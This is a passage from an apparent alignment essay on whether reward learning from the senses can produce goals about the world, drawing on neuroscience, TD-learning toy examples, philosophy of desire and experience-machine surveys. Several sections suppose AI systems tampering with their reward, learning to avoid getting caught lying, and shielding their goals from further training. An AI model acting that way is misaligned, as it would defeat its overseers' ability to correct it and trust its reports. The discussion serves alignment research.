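The rewards discussed so far come from the body, but people also spend hours on sudoku. Molinaro and Collins cite studies in which monkeys worked on puzzles for long periods with no outside reward, and others in which receiving information produced brain responses similar to those for food or drink, even when the information was useless. Information is an odd kind of sensory reward because its value depends on what the learner already knows. For example, the last page of a detective story is informative only on the first reading, even though the same light reaches the reader's eyes each time.

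Chosen goals can also turn a neutral event into a reward. Runners judge their marathon times against targets they set beforehand, so the same time can please one runner and disappoint another. People can also assign value to a new, meaningless outcome that fits their current goal, then learn from it as if it were a reward. For example, a player who has just heard that green triangles win can immediately start learning from them.

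*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that living agents typically have no true reward function independent of their goals, since what counts as reward depends on what they are pursuing at the moment. This is a theoretical proposal, and the results on sugar and water show that at least some rewards work without any chosen goal. But the proposal raises a difficulty for the argument about AI. If a runner finds a fast time rewarding only because they already have the goal of running fast, that reward can't also explain where the goal came from. An explanation that starts with sensory reward has to trace such goals back to rewards that didn't depend on earlier goals, and nobody has done this in detail for sudoku.

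### Innate responses to other people

People seem to respond to each other from birth. Johnson and colleagues (1991) found that babies in their first hour turned their heads and eyes farther to follow a moving drawing of a face than a scrambled version. DeCasper and Fifer (1980) gave newborns a pacifier that controlled a tape recorder, and the babies changed how they sucked to hear their mother's voice rather than another woman's. Löken and colleagues (2009) recorded from human nerve fibers that respond best to slow strokes on the skin, at about 1 to 10 centimeters per second, which are also the speeds people rate as most pleasant.

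The voice experiment is the clearest evidence of reward, because the babies worked to hear the voices. But babies can hear in the womb, so they may have learned to prefer their mother's voice before birth. Babies could follow a face because it holds their attention, without finding it rewarding.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes proposes how simple responses like these could develop into concern for people who are absent. He suggests that the brainstem has crude, innate detectors for faces, voices and human touch. When these detectors fire, another circuit learns which activity in the brain's world model goes with the presence of a person. The circuit stops learning when the detectors stop firing, but it keeps running, so the thought of an absent friend can activate it, and the thought of that friend in pain can produce a negative reward.

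Byrnes illustrates this with an all-powerful being who offers him a button. Pressing it would get his spouse a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of peaceful aliens too far away for anyone on Earth ever to observe. He would refuse, and he thinks his displeasure at the idea would be as real as the pain of stubbing a toe. The aliens have never triggered his innate detectors and might not have faces, but he can still think of them as beings who suffer.

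The pause in learning is essential to this account because if the circuit kept learning when nobody was around, it would learn that thoughts of absent people come with no face, voice or touch, and would stop responding to them. Byrnes compares this to a fear of spiders. If the idea of a spider causes alarm, encountering thousands of harmless spiders may not correct the fear, because the brain has no separate signal that alarm was the wrong response.

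If Byrnes is right, the brain's reward depends on activity in its world model as well as on its senses. A program that checks a camera image computes a reward r(o) from the observation o, while in his account the brain computes something more like r(o, m), where m is the activity in the world model. For example, two parents looking at silent phones see almost the same thing, but the one who believes his child is missing is in distress, while the one who believes her child is asleep at a friend's house is not.

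We could still loosely call this sensory reward, since the parents' beliefs came from earlier inputs and from brains that genes helped to build. But it is closer to Hibbard's proposal, in which an agent computes utility from its model of the world, than to a program that scores images. The reward system itself may therefore help direct human goals at the world, before learning attaches value to anything. If so, people are weaker evidence about what an AI would learn from a reward that depended only on its camera.

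Byrnes calls his account oversimplified, and the evidence from newborns supports only its starting point, that people respond to each other from very early in life. A reader of the essay objected that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves, saw them suffer and felt little compassion. The reader thinks that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, which people absorb into their world models and eventually come to feel. Innate detectors may explain why people feel compassion at all, but they explain much less about whom people feel it for.

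### What genes can specify

The third step of the argument is that genes did not directly specify people's goals. Turner defended this in a 2022 essay, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Genes can guide the wiring between taste receptors and the brainstem, because tongues develop in much the same way in everyone. But a concept such as death or one's own family forms through experience, in patterns of connections that vary from one brain to another, so genes cannot contain its location. Turner concludes that the genome can't directly link a reward to the thought of a child in danger.

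Byrnes's detectors offer a way around this problem. The genes would only need to build a few crude detectors and a circuit that learns to find the matching activity in each brain, without specifying where the concept of a person will form. This is compatible with Turner's claim about direct specification, but it would give genes much more influence over learned concepts than his argument might suggest.

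The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that Turner and Pope's theory, which is built on general learning from simple rewards, leaves too little room for the findings of behavior genetics. Twin studies have found that political, religious and moral attitudes are heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the variation between people. These studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' scores on some attitude correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins' at 0.35, the simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 0.50. In 2015 Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies and found an average heritability of 49% across all the traits covered, most of which were not values.

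But heritability does not show how genes have their effect. Coriander tastes of soap to some people, partly because of their genes, so disliking it is somewhat heritable even though no gene contains the concept of coriander. Pope thinks most genetic influence on values works this way, through differences in reward circuits, or through genes that affect what surroundings a person ends up in. Heritability also measures only differences between people. If nearly all parents love their children, twin studies of that love may find little heritable variation, even if it depends heavily on genes.

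The twin studies are therefore evidence against the view that upbringing alone determines what people value. They don't help us choose between Turner's account and Byrnes's, because genes that alter a taste receptor and genes that alter a circuit for compassion could have similar effects on the statistics.

### Evolution as the trainer

Yudkowsky compares AI training to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced people who are indifferent to it, as their use of contraception shows. If the comparison holds, training that selects an AI just as intensely for one result could produce a mind that wants something else.

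Turner and Pope prefer to compare AI training with learning within a lifetime, because evolution never trained anyone's goals directly. It selected genes that build a learning process and a set of reward circuits, which shape a person's goals over one lifetime. If we knew everything about someone's learning process, reward circuits and surroundings, we would learn nothing more about their goals from how evolution produced them. An AI likewise has a learning process, a reward function and a training environment.

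Individual learning also provides billions of cases to study, while the human species evolved only once. Pope roughly estimated that 66% of our expectations on this question should come from how individuals learn, 4% from evolution, and the rest from fields such as economics and machine learning.

The two comparisons lead to different expectations. People's goals have little to do with genetic fitness but are fairly closely related to what they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs usually doesn't want a future without them. Even so, learning within a lifetime can fail to produce the goals the teacher wanted. One of Pope's critics gave the example of a gay man growing up in a hostile community who, after a few bad reactions, pretends to be straight until he can leave. The community's punishments change his behavior but not his desires, which is the result an AI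 developer would fear.

A more serious objection to Turner and Pope is that evolution selected the reward circuits themselves. Suppose some ancient parents had reward circuits that made a quiet baby as satisfying as a healthy one. They would have left fewer descendants, and their circuits would have become rarer. Human rewards have therefore been selected over many generations for the behavior they lead to, unlike a reward that a programmer writes in an afternoon. The human case still shows that a learner with the right rewards can develop goals about the world, but it doesn't show that a simple, hand-written reward would be enough. Finding a good reward for an AI might require a search much like evolution's.

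Pope replies that people who are blind from birth grow up with ordinary human values. They get none of the rewards that depend on sight, and much of the brain area that would have handled vision is used for other things. Blindness was such a disadvantage for our ancestors that evolution probably had little opportunity to adjust for it. So in Pope's view, human values cannot depend on every detail of the reward circuits being right.

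This is good evidence that people can do without one set of inputs, but blind children still hear voices and feel touch, so most of the detectors in Byrnes's account would still work. Psychopathy suggests that other parts are harder to replace. Some people grow up in ordinary families and understand others well enough to manipulate them, but feel little compassion. Twin studies attribute a substantial part of the variation in such traits to genes. A designer who copied only the brain's rewards for food, warmth and the absence of pain might similarly get a learner that models other people accurately but doesn't care about them.

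## How could reward from the senses attach a goal to something outside them?

Even with the right reward circuits, a learner has to get from sensing a friendly voice or a warm touch to caring about the person behind it. Turner and Byrnes disagree about some details, but both rely on a mechanism with the same four stages. First, the brain learns to predict what it will sense, and in doing so builds a world model that includes things it can't sense directly. Second, a reward arrives. Third, credit assignment strengthens the parts of the model that were active at the time. Fourth, when the brain later considers a plan, it uses these learned values to judge the situation the plan would bring about. If one of the strengthened parts represents a friend, plans that involve the friend will look attractive.

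In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes attributes these stages to two learning algorithms that run throughout life. One learns about the world from the senses and finds plans, and the other updates desires in response to reward. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes their world model but not their desires. Someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it changes their world model and also comes to want to do it again.

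### Learning to predict

A single observation often isn't enough to tell what state the world is in. After a ball rolls behind a sofa, a camera sees the same empty floor as it would if there were no ball. A system that predicts from the current image alone will be wrong when the ball comes out the other side, but a system that keeps track of the hidden ball can be right. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a common design for this. The system computes its internal representation z from the previous representation, its last action a and the new observation o:

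z_t = φ(z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t).

A second component predicts the next representation from the current one and the next action. A variable that behaves like a hidden ball improves these predictions, so training tends to produce one, even if nobody specifies that balls exist.

There is also a mathematical argument that capable agents can't do without a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that receive a goal as an input and try to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals. Suppose the agent's failure rate is f, meaning that for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − f times the best possible chance. Let p be the true probability that some action leads from one state to another. By seeing which actions the agent chooses for different goals, we can then estimate p with an error of at most

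√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) ).

If p is 0.5 and f is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101, and about 0.02 when n is 1,001.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the furnace from the diamond room makes a diamond 70% of the time. We ask the agent to run it 100 times and to commit beforehand to making either at most k diamonds or more than k. The better choice is "more than k" when k is below 70 and "at most k" when k is 70 or higher, so we can estimate the furnace's reliability from the k at which the agent switches. An agent that makes these choices well must have that information somewhere, however it works inside. Richens and colleagues proved that agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception and need no world model.

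The theorem supports the first stage of the mechanism, but it doesn't show what agents want. It assumes that an agent's goals are known and uses them to recover the agent's model of the world. Recovering unknown goals from behavior is a different problem, and solving it fully requires observing the agent in several environments. Richens and colleagues also point out that they proved only that the model exists, not how the agent uses it. Their proof covers only environments the agent can observe completely, so it doesn't apply to hidden balls.

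*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to environments the agent can only partly observe. The goals in this version still concern the true state, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out. If the goals concern only observations, the agent may not need to know the world behind them. If every state looks the same, it has nothing to learn. But we can't treat a world model as evidence of a goal about the world, because an agent in the diamond room that wants only the image still has to understand the furnace, the camera and the picture to get it.

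### Assigning credit

The usual rule for assigning credit is temporal-difference learning, whose prediction error matched the dopamine recordings. Here V(s) is the estimated reward to come from s, the situation as the agent's world model represents it. When the agent moves to situation s′ and receives reward r, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is again the discount factor. If events turn out better than the agent estimated, δ is positive and V(s) goes up. Through the term V(s′), value also spreads to earlier events, as it did from the juice to the light in the monkey experiment.

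Most situations are new in some way, so a separate value for each would be of little use. A simple alternative is to give each feature of the representation a weight and add up the weights of the active features to get V(s). After each step, the weight of every active feature changes by αδ, where the learning rate α controls how fast the weights move. The other weights stay the same.

This made-up example is far simpler than any brain. An agent meets a dog in every episode. It sees the dog in a third of the episodes, hears it in another third and touches it in the rest. Each meeting gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so V(s′) is 0. The agent has one feature for each sense. Its world model also supplies a feature for "dog present", which is active in every episode. All weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1.

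Suppose the agent first sees the dog. It expected no reward, so the error is 1, and the weights of "dog present" and "seen" both rise to 0.1. Next it hears the dog. The "dog present" weight now leads it to expect a reward of 0.1, so the error is 0.9 and "dog present" rises to 0.19. When it then touches the dog, the error is 0.81, and "dog present" rises to 0.271.

After a few dozen episodes, the dog feature's weight settles at about 3/4 and each sense's weight at about 1/4. These values follow from two facts. The dog's weight and any one sense's weight must add up to 1, or the agent would still be making errors. The dog's weight also always equals the sum of the three senses' weights, because every change to it comes with an equal change to one of them.

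These weights also apply to situations the agent has never met. If it infers that a dog is behind a closed door, the situation is worth 3/4, even though it senses nothing. If it sees a picture of a dog and recognizes it as a picture, only "seen" is active, and the situation is worth 1/4. The agent now places most of the value on a hidden cause, the dog, although every reward came through the senses.

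### The dog or the reward

All these episodes involve reward as well as the dog, and a sufficiently sophisticated agent may notice this. Suppose we add a feature for "reward is coming" that is also active in every episode. It and the dog feature then settle at 3/7 each, and each sense at 1/7. The agent's predictions are just as accurate as before, so training does not push it to change. But it now places equal value on a hidden dog that brings no reward and a reward that comes with no dog. A preference between these two would show whether its goal is about the dog.

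Small changes to the training move the weights a long way. The table lists where they settle in five versions of the example.

| Version | "Dog present" | Each sense | "Reward is coming" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept of reward | 3/4 | 1/4 | none |
| Concept of reward from the start | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| Concept from the start, and the agent also gets rewards of 1 for food | 3/11 | 1/11 | 7/11 |
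| Concept forms only after the other weights have settled | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| As in the previous row, but the agent then repeatedly gets reward by tampering | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the version with food, "reward is coming" is the only feature that all rewards share, so it ends up with the most value. This is a worrying result when applied to AI systems that get reward for thousands of unrelated tasks.

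The fourth version is more encouraging. By the time the agent understands reward, the dog and the senses already predict it perfectly. The prediction error is 0, so the new feature gains no value. This is the blocking effect that Kamin found in animals. The order in which an agent learns things can therefore affect what it ends up valuing, even if its final predictions are the same.

The last version illustrates Byrnes's main worry. He argues that continued learning makes desires match the reward function ever more closely, including the parts its designers got wrong. Here, the dog keeps its value only until the agent finds reward without a dog. When tampering activates only the "reward is coming" feature, the errors raise that feature's weight and then lower the others, until the dog is worth nothing. This result depends on which features the agent has. If it also has a separate feature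 for tampering, that feature gets some of the credit and the dog keeps a weight of about 0.48.

An agent that foresees such a change can try to avoid it. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration and notes that it protects bad desires as well as good ones.

Byrnes also doubts that the goal a designer wants will usually be the easier one to learn. If an AI is penalized for lying, he thinks it would learn not to get caught before it learned not to mislead people, because getting caught is more directly connected to people's immediate reactions. The dog example avoids this problem by supplying a convenient feature for the dog at the start.

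### Training an AI to want diamonds

In 2022, Turner described how designers might train an AI to make diamonds. His plan relied on both a convenient concept and the right order of learning. He made up many of the details and didn't present the plan as his best guess about how advanced AI would arrive. He wanted to test whether designers can aim a system at something they have chosen, so whether the AI kills everyone doesn't matter for this purpose.

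A large network first learns to predict many kinds of data, which should give it a concept of diamonds. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them. The trainers introduce reward only after this, first for approaching a diamond and later for completing harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, that end near one. To keep the robot from learning to like gems or shiny objects in general, they sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the robot for approaching.

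The rule from the dog example shows what these replacements would achieve. If "diamond" and "shiny" are both active whenever the robot gets a reward of 1, each settles at 1/2. If the trainers add episodes in which a shiny object that isn't a diamond brings no reward, "shiny" falls to 0 and "diamond" rises to 1. But if the robot also has a feature for "reward is coming" from the start, the same training leaves that feature and "diamond" at 1/2 each. The trainers can't separate the two, because they can't reward the robot for a diamond without also activating "reward is coming".

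Turner's plan therefore depends on the robot coming to care about diamonds before it starts to think about its own training. He expected it to develop a weaker desire for reward later. By then it would be clever enough to protect its interest in diamonds from further training, like the AI in his banana example.

Turner left open how to ensure that the concept of a diamond forms and that reward attaches to it. He also didn't know whether the goal would survive a large change in the robot's understanding of itself, such as discovering that it is a program running on a server farm. He later pointed out that language models already have the concept of reward when reward training begins. This raises another difficulty for his diamond plan, because its network would start with the same kind of broad predictive training. The network might know what reward is without connecting the idea to its own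 situation, but the plan can no longer depend on the concept forming late.

### Two ways to judge a plan

Suppose the agent in the dog example discovers a switch that gives it a reward of 1 with no dog nearby. If it judges the switch by the reward its world model predicts, the switch scores 1. It could instead imagine the situation after flipping the switch and apply its present weights to that situation. With the weights in the first row of the table, the switch would then score 0, because there would be no dog and nothing to see, hear or touch. A visit to a real dog scores 1 by either method. The two methods agree throughout training and differ only on options like the switch.

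In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski uses the term "observation-utility agent" for an agent that judges plans with its current utility function instead of predicting the score that function will give later. Such an agent has no reason to replace its utility function with one that always gives the highest score, because it judges the replacement by the function it has now. Byrnes gives the human example of a man who has spent years campaigning for nuclear disarmament and won't accept a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He judges the drug by what he wants now, and it would do nothing to get rid of the weapons.

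This explains how an agent can refuse to tamper with its reward, but an agent of this kind won't necessarily refuse. With the weights in the second row of the table, the switch scores 3/7. The agent would still prefer an ordinary dog with an ordinary reward, which scores 1, but it would choose the switch over the picture of a dog. In the last row, the agent's present values already favor reward, so judging by them doesn't keep it from tampering.

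An observation-utility agent can also fool itself through its inputs. Demski's example is a system whose utility function recognizes successful bridge-building from camera images. The system could score well without changing that function by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Designers could add the video as an example of what not to do, but they can't foresee every trick, and the system may keep getting cleverer while the function stays the same.

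Demski next suggests applying the function to the state of the world model, much as Hibbard proposed. Such a system could reject a new trick for the right reason, which is that the plan doesn't involve building a bridge. But it might instead learn that a bridge is whatever people labeled as one, so Demski proposes that people also judge invented cases, including imaginary worlds in which nobody is labeling anything. That would require the system to explain its ideas about the world in terms people can understand, which is itself a hard problem.

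To refuse the switch for the dog's sake, an agent must therefore have values attached to the right part of its world model and judge plans by its present values. Temporal-difference learning can attach values there, but it doesn't make the attachment permanent. If the dog stops bringing rewards and the agent keeps learning, the dog's weight goes back to 0. A parent's concern for a child who has moved abroad doesn't usually fade like this. Some other part of the mechanism must explain why it lasts, such as the pause in learning that Byrnes proposes for compassion.

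### What makes a representation about a dog?

The example assumed that one feature stands for the dog. Philosophers disagree about what would make this true, and Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, considers this question the hard part of explaining what people value.

Fred Dretske developed an answer based on learning. The philosopher Stephen Stich explains it using a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food when a light is on. The rat has an internal state that indicates the light. Through conditioning, this state comes to cause bar-pressing because it indicates the light, and indicating the light thereby becomes its function. For Dretske, an indicator with this kind of function is a representation. So the training that gives the dog feature its value could also make that feature about the dog.

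But the rat's internal state also indicates a pattern on the rat's retina. That pattern was there every time the light led to food, so there seems to be as much reason to say the state represents the pattern as to say it represents the light.

Karen Neander's solution uses an asymmetry in the chain of causes. When a toad sees a worm, the image on its retina carries information about the worm but not vice versa, which favors the worm over the image. But if we always prefer the more distant cause, it isn't obvious where to stop, since the light in the rat's box also carries information about the switch that turned it on.

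Peter Schulte extended Neander's theory by appealing to perceptual constancy. A sheet of paper looks white both at noon and by lamplight, although very different light reaches the eye. The visual state stays the same when the light changes but the paper doesn't, so the paper is a better candidate than the light for what that state represents. Balthazar argues in *Constancy and Colour Chemistry* that the details of how light stimulates the visual system undermine this explanation. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that recent informational theories still pick out things at the wrong point in the causal chain leading to a perception.

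The dog feature has a kind of constancy too, because it is active whether the agent sees, hears or touches the dog. But a feature for "some dog-like signal is reaching me" would be active in the same episodes and would also settle at 3/4. An agent with that feature would lose interest in a dog once a door hid it, and would be happy with a recording of a bark. Reward during training can't determine which feature the agent has. Prediction might, because a model in which dogs vanish behind doors will be wrong when the doors open. If so, what the world model learned without reward largely determines whether the agent values the dog or the signal.

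### Desire as reward

Dretske also suggested that an animal's desires determine which states of affairs drive its reward learning, and Timothy Schroeder developed this into a full theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) summarizes the theory as the claim that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Schroeder's book, *Three Faces of Desire*, explains the reasoning. In learning theory, a reward is whatever drives a certain kind of learning, while in ordinary speech it is being given something one desires. If these turn out to be the same thing, we can learn what desire is from the science of reward learning.

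Suppose Juan, who is learning to dance, makes a good step and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile, or the approval it shows, counts as a reward, and the theory implies that Juan wanted it. In the same way, a parent has an ultimate desire for a child's safety if the parent's brain treats that safety as a reward. The theory therefore allows desires about the world, provided that representations of the world drive the learning.

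Many philosophers find this theory hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it implies a creature that could neither act nor feel might still desire sunny days, as long as it could represent them and learn from them in the right way. Most people think desires have something to do with actions and feelings. Schroeder can reply that familiar things sometimes turn out to have a surprising nature, but that is harder to accept about desire, which people know so well from their own lives.

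In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) agrees that desire belongs to the reward system but locates it in the rewards the system expects, not the ones it receives. In Pober's example, Marge is sure she will hate frog legs, but she tries them at dinner out of politeness and loves them. Schroeder's theory implies that she had wanted them, or something that tastes like them, all along. Pober finds it more natural to say that she acquired the desire at that dinner.

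Pober's main argument is that a desire has to cause the action that gets the desired thing, so it must be active before that thing arrives, and only expected reward is active early enough. Schroeder and his coauthor Arpaly had considered this option and rejected it because an expectation is a prediction, which can be true or false, and they hold that a desire can be neither.

The program in the diamond room gives reward for images, so if we count the program as part of the agent, Schroeder's theory implies that the agent wants images, whatever values it has learned. For the agent to want the diamond on this theory, the reward would have to respond instead to the agent's belief that the diamond was there. Pober's theory more easily allows a desire for diamonds, because the agent may have come to expect reward from the diamond itself. Pober distinguishes things that are directly rewarding from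 cues that only predict them, and the diamond here seems more like a cue, but Pober accepts that people can come to want such cues for their own sake.

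## Would people leave reality for a perfect simulation?

With a theory of desire, we can state what it would take for someone to want a diamond and not just the image of one. Philosophers have tried to find out whether people actually want the real thing by asking them to imagine a machine that supplies perfect images of everything.

### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain to give you any experience you like. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While you are in the tank, you don't know you are there. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look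 after them.

Nozick expected readers to refuse, and suggested three reasons. People want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only for that reason. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone long in the tank is brave or kind. Many also want contact with something deeper than a human-made world.

Nozick then imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result you would have achieved yourself. If you wanted only the results, this should satisfy you. He suspected that it wouldn't, because people want to live their own lives rather than have a machine do it for them. That desire is also about the real world, since it concerns who did what, and a convincing feeling of having done it would not be enough.

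In a second version, from 1989, you enter for the rest of your life and forget that you chose to. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and you can choose to add a random device so that your experiences aren't predictable. Like plan D in the diamond room, which involves a picture and an erased memory, this offer should appeal to an agent that cares only about its experiences but not to one that wants a real diamond.

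Nozick claimed that people want some things besides experiences, and that contact with reality is good for people whether or not they want it. Later writers have often treated these as a single claim. Philosophers have mostly discussed the second, because they used the machine as an objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. The argument about human goals needs only the first, because people could want contact with reality even if they were mistaken to value it.

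The 1989 text also contains an example without any technology. Suppose a man's friends only pretend to admire his work, his partner is unfaithful and his apparently loving children detest him, but he never finds out. Few parents would wish such a life on a child, however happy it felt. According to Nozick, the man enjoys these things because he believes they are real, and "he wants them to be so". The pleasure follows from the belief, so it is unlikely to be what he wanted in the first place.

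### How many people refuse?

Nozick reported an intuition and did not survey anyone. In August 2012, the philosopher Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 scenario, among others, to first-year students in two philosophy and two marketing classes. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of the 79 students who received Nozick's scenario (84%) preferred to stay in reality. The philosophy and marketing students' answers did not differ significantly.

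Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version of the thought experiment and found that 71% refused to enter the machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. When they offered a pill that would make life feel much better but leave the person in the ordinary world, 53% accepted, compared with 29% for the machine. Mousa (2024), in *'Experience machines'*, reports that 89% would take a different pill, one that improves a person's abilities without altering their perception of reality.

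Hindriks thinks these figures fit Nozick's view, since people became more willing as the offer left them in closer contact with reality. That reading is reasonable, but the pill is also more familiar than the machine and doesn't require anyone to float in a tank. Someone who takes it keeps their real friends and feels happier around them than the circumstances justify, so the choice is also partly about whether feelings should suit the situation.

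### Reversing the choice

People might refuse the machine just because it would be a change. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by reversing the choice. Students read a scenario in which they were told that their whole life so far had come from a machine they had been connected to by mistake. They could stay connected and forget the conversation, or return to their real life. Each group of 24 students got a different description of their life outside the machine.

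| Life outside the machine | Stay in the machine | Return to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| No description | about half | about half |
| Only that it is nothing like the life so far | 59% | 41% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

The 13% is three people. The figure has long been cited in the literature, sometimes without mention of the prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, contrasts it with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine and attributes the drop to reversing the choice. But most people would avoid a maximum-security prison if they could, and someone can do that while caring a great deal about reality. The neutral and Monaco versions make a fairer comparison, and about half returned in those. With 24 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way,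 so we can't tell from these versions whether a majority would leave.

A drop from 84% to about half is still large. De Brigard attributed it to status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are that the merits of the options don't explain. Another possible explanation is that students who had just learned that a pleasure machine produces an ordinary life of bills and lectures might reasonably expect something worse outside. Leaving also means losing everyone you know. The scenario doesn't specify whether the other people in the machine are real people connected to it, so a student who assumed they were could see staying as a way to keep real friends.

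Basil Smith also raised the problem of relationships in 2011, and objected that De Brigard's groups were too small, consisted only of students, and that De Brigard gave too little information about the procedure. Smith surveyed people from two countries and a range of backgrounds. In his neutral scenario, returning to reality meant starting life again, and 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's closest equivalent. The broader sample therefore didn't bring back the preference for reality. But Smith's results also indicated that the loss of relationships had made status quo bias look stronger in De Brigard's experiment than it was. Weijers accepts this but thinks a substantial bias would remain after allowing for it.

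### What status quo bias can explain

The bias is well documented outside philosophy. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students randomly received a mug or a chocolate bar for filling out a survey and could then swap. If the rewards were split evenly, about half the students should have received the one they liked less, whichever was more popular, but only about 10% swapped. In another study, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable, expensive service preferred what they had, as did 58% of those with cheap, unreliable service. Only 6% of each group wanted the other group's service.

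One common explanation is that people give a possible loss about twice the weight of an equal gain. In a made-up example, Anna cares only about how her life feels, and rates her real life at 10 and life in the machine at 15. Ben rates the experiences the same but adds 8 points for living in reality, so his totals are 18 and 15. Under this rule, each will switch only if the new life is worth more than twice the one they would lose.

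| | Without bias | Starting in reality | Starting in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (real life 10, machine 15) | Machine | Stays in reality, since 15 is less than 20 | Stays in the machine, since 10 is less than 30 |
| Ben (real life 18, machine 15) | Reality | Stays in reality, since 15 is less than 36 | Stays in the machine, since 18 is less than 30 |

Anna and Ben give the same answers as each other to Nozick's and De Brigard's questions, although only one of them has a world-directed goal. So when people choose to stay where they are in both versions, we learn that they have the bias, but not what they would want without it. Nozick's original result is therefore weaker evidence for people like Ben than it first appeared, and the reversed result is no better as evidence for people like Anna.

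*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to the distorting influences, since life in an untried machine is risky. Risk aversion could also explain why some people who want only good experiences refuse the machine, but that would not show that every refusal has such a cause.

### Advice for a stranger

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about someone else. His students read about a stranger named Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must choose one permanently, and will forget having chosen. The students had to pick the option that would be best for Boris, ignoring his family, friends and society. About 55% picked the machine.

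Only 16% had chosen to enter Nozick's machine, so the difference is roughly 40 points. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 of those points to rewriting the scenario to remove distractions, while still asking students about themselves. Asking about a stranger adds 12, and giving that stranger a past divided between the machine and reality adds another 12. A 2011 round gave a similar estimate for the last step. Of 93 students who read about a stranger without the divided past, 45 recommended the machine, compared with 75 of 124 when the stranger had one.

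The last step is meant to measure status quo bias, but it also changes what the students know about Boris. If nearly all of his worst experiences were in reality, his real life sounds bleak. A student who cares about reality could still think Boris has suffered enough there.

*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) argues that someone can value both pleasure and reality and think that a large enough gain in one outweighs a loss of the other. On this view, the students who recommended the machine may still have counted the loss of reality against it. De Brigard's results also fit this view. If his participants hadn't cared how their lives felt, they should have found the prison no less attractive than Monaco. If they had cared only about how their lives felt, it would be harder to explain why half of them left for Monaco, although some may just have liked the idea of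 being rich.

The stranger scenario is also limited as evidence about people's goals, because advice to Boris reflects what the adviser thinks would be good for him. A student might want to spend her own life doing real research and still think that a stranger, whose ambitions she doesn't know, would be better off with the fun. The version about oneself is more informative about what people aim for in their own choices, though it leaves more room for bias.

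Accepting the machine doesn't imply wanting only pleasure, either. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that Nozick's machine and its successors offer a rich life, possibly including chances to pursue truth or beauty. Inglis therefore proposed a machine that provides only pleasure, and found that people widely rejected it. This is evidence against the view that people want only pleasure, but it doesn't show that they want anything outside their own experience. Someone might refuse constant pleasure because they prefer varied experiences, such as falling in love, climbing a mountain and solving a hard problem, without caring whether these are simulated.

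### Two lives that feel the same

A more direct test makes the two lives equally pleasant. In the diamond room, the equivalent is a choice between a furnace and a picture that are equally likely to produce an image of a diamond. An agent that cares only about the image has no reason to prefer either one, so if an agent keeps choosing the furnace, something other than the image must be affecting its choice.

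Rowland gave a version of this test to 81 people recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. In the scenario, a character named Boris had enjoyed reality and the machine equally, and would be just as happy, for just as long, whichever he chose. The instructions ruled out malfunctions. Of the 81 people, 73 (90%) said that Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

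Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this mistake severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that people who thought the choice made no difference would have split about evenly between the two boxes. Only eight people ticked the machine, which would suggest about sixteen such people at most. The written explanations suggest far fewer, since only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. The missing option probably didn't change the result much.

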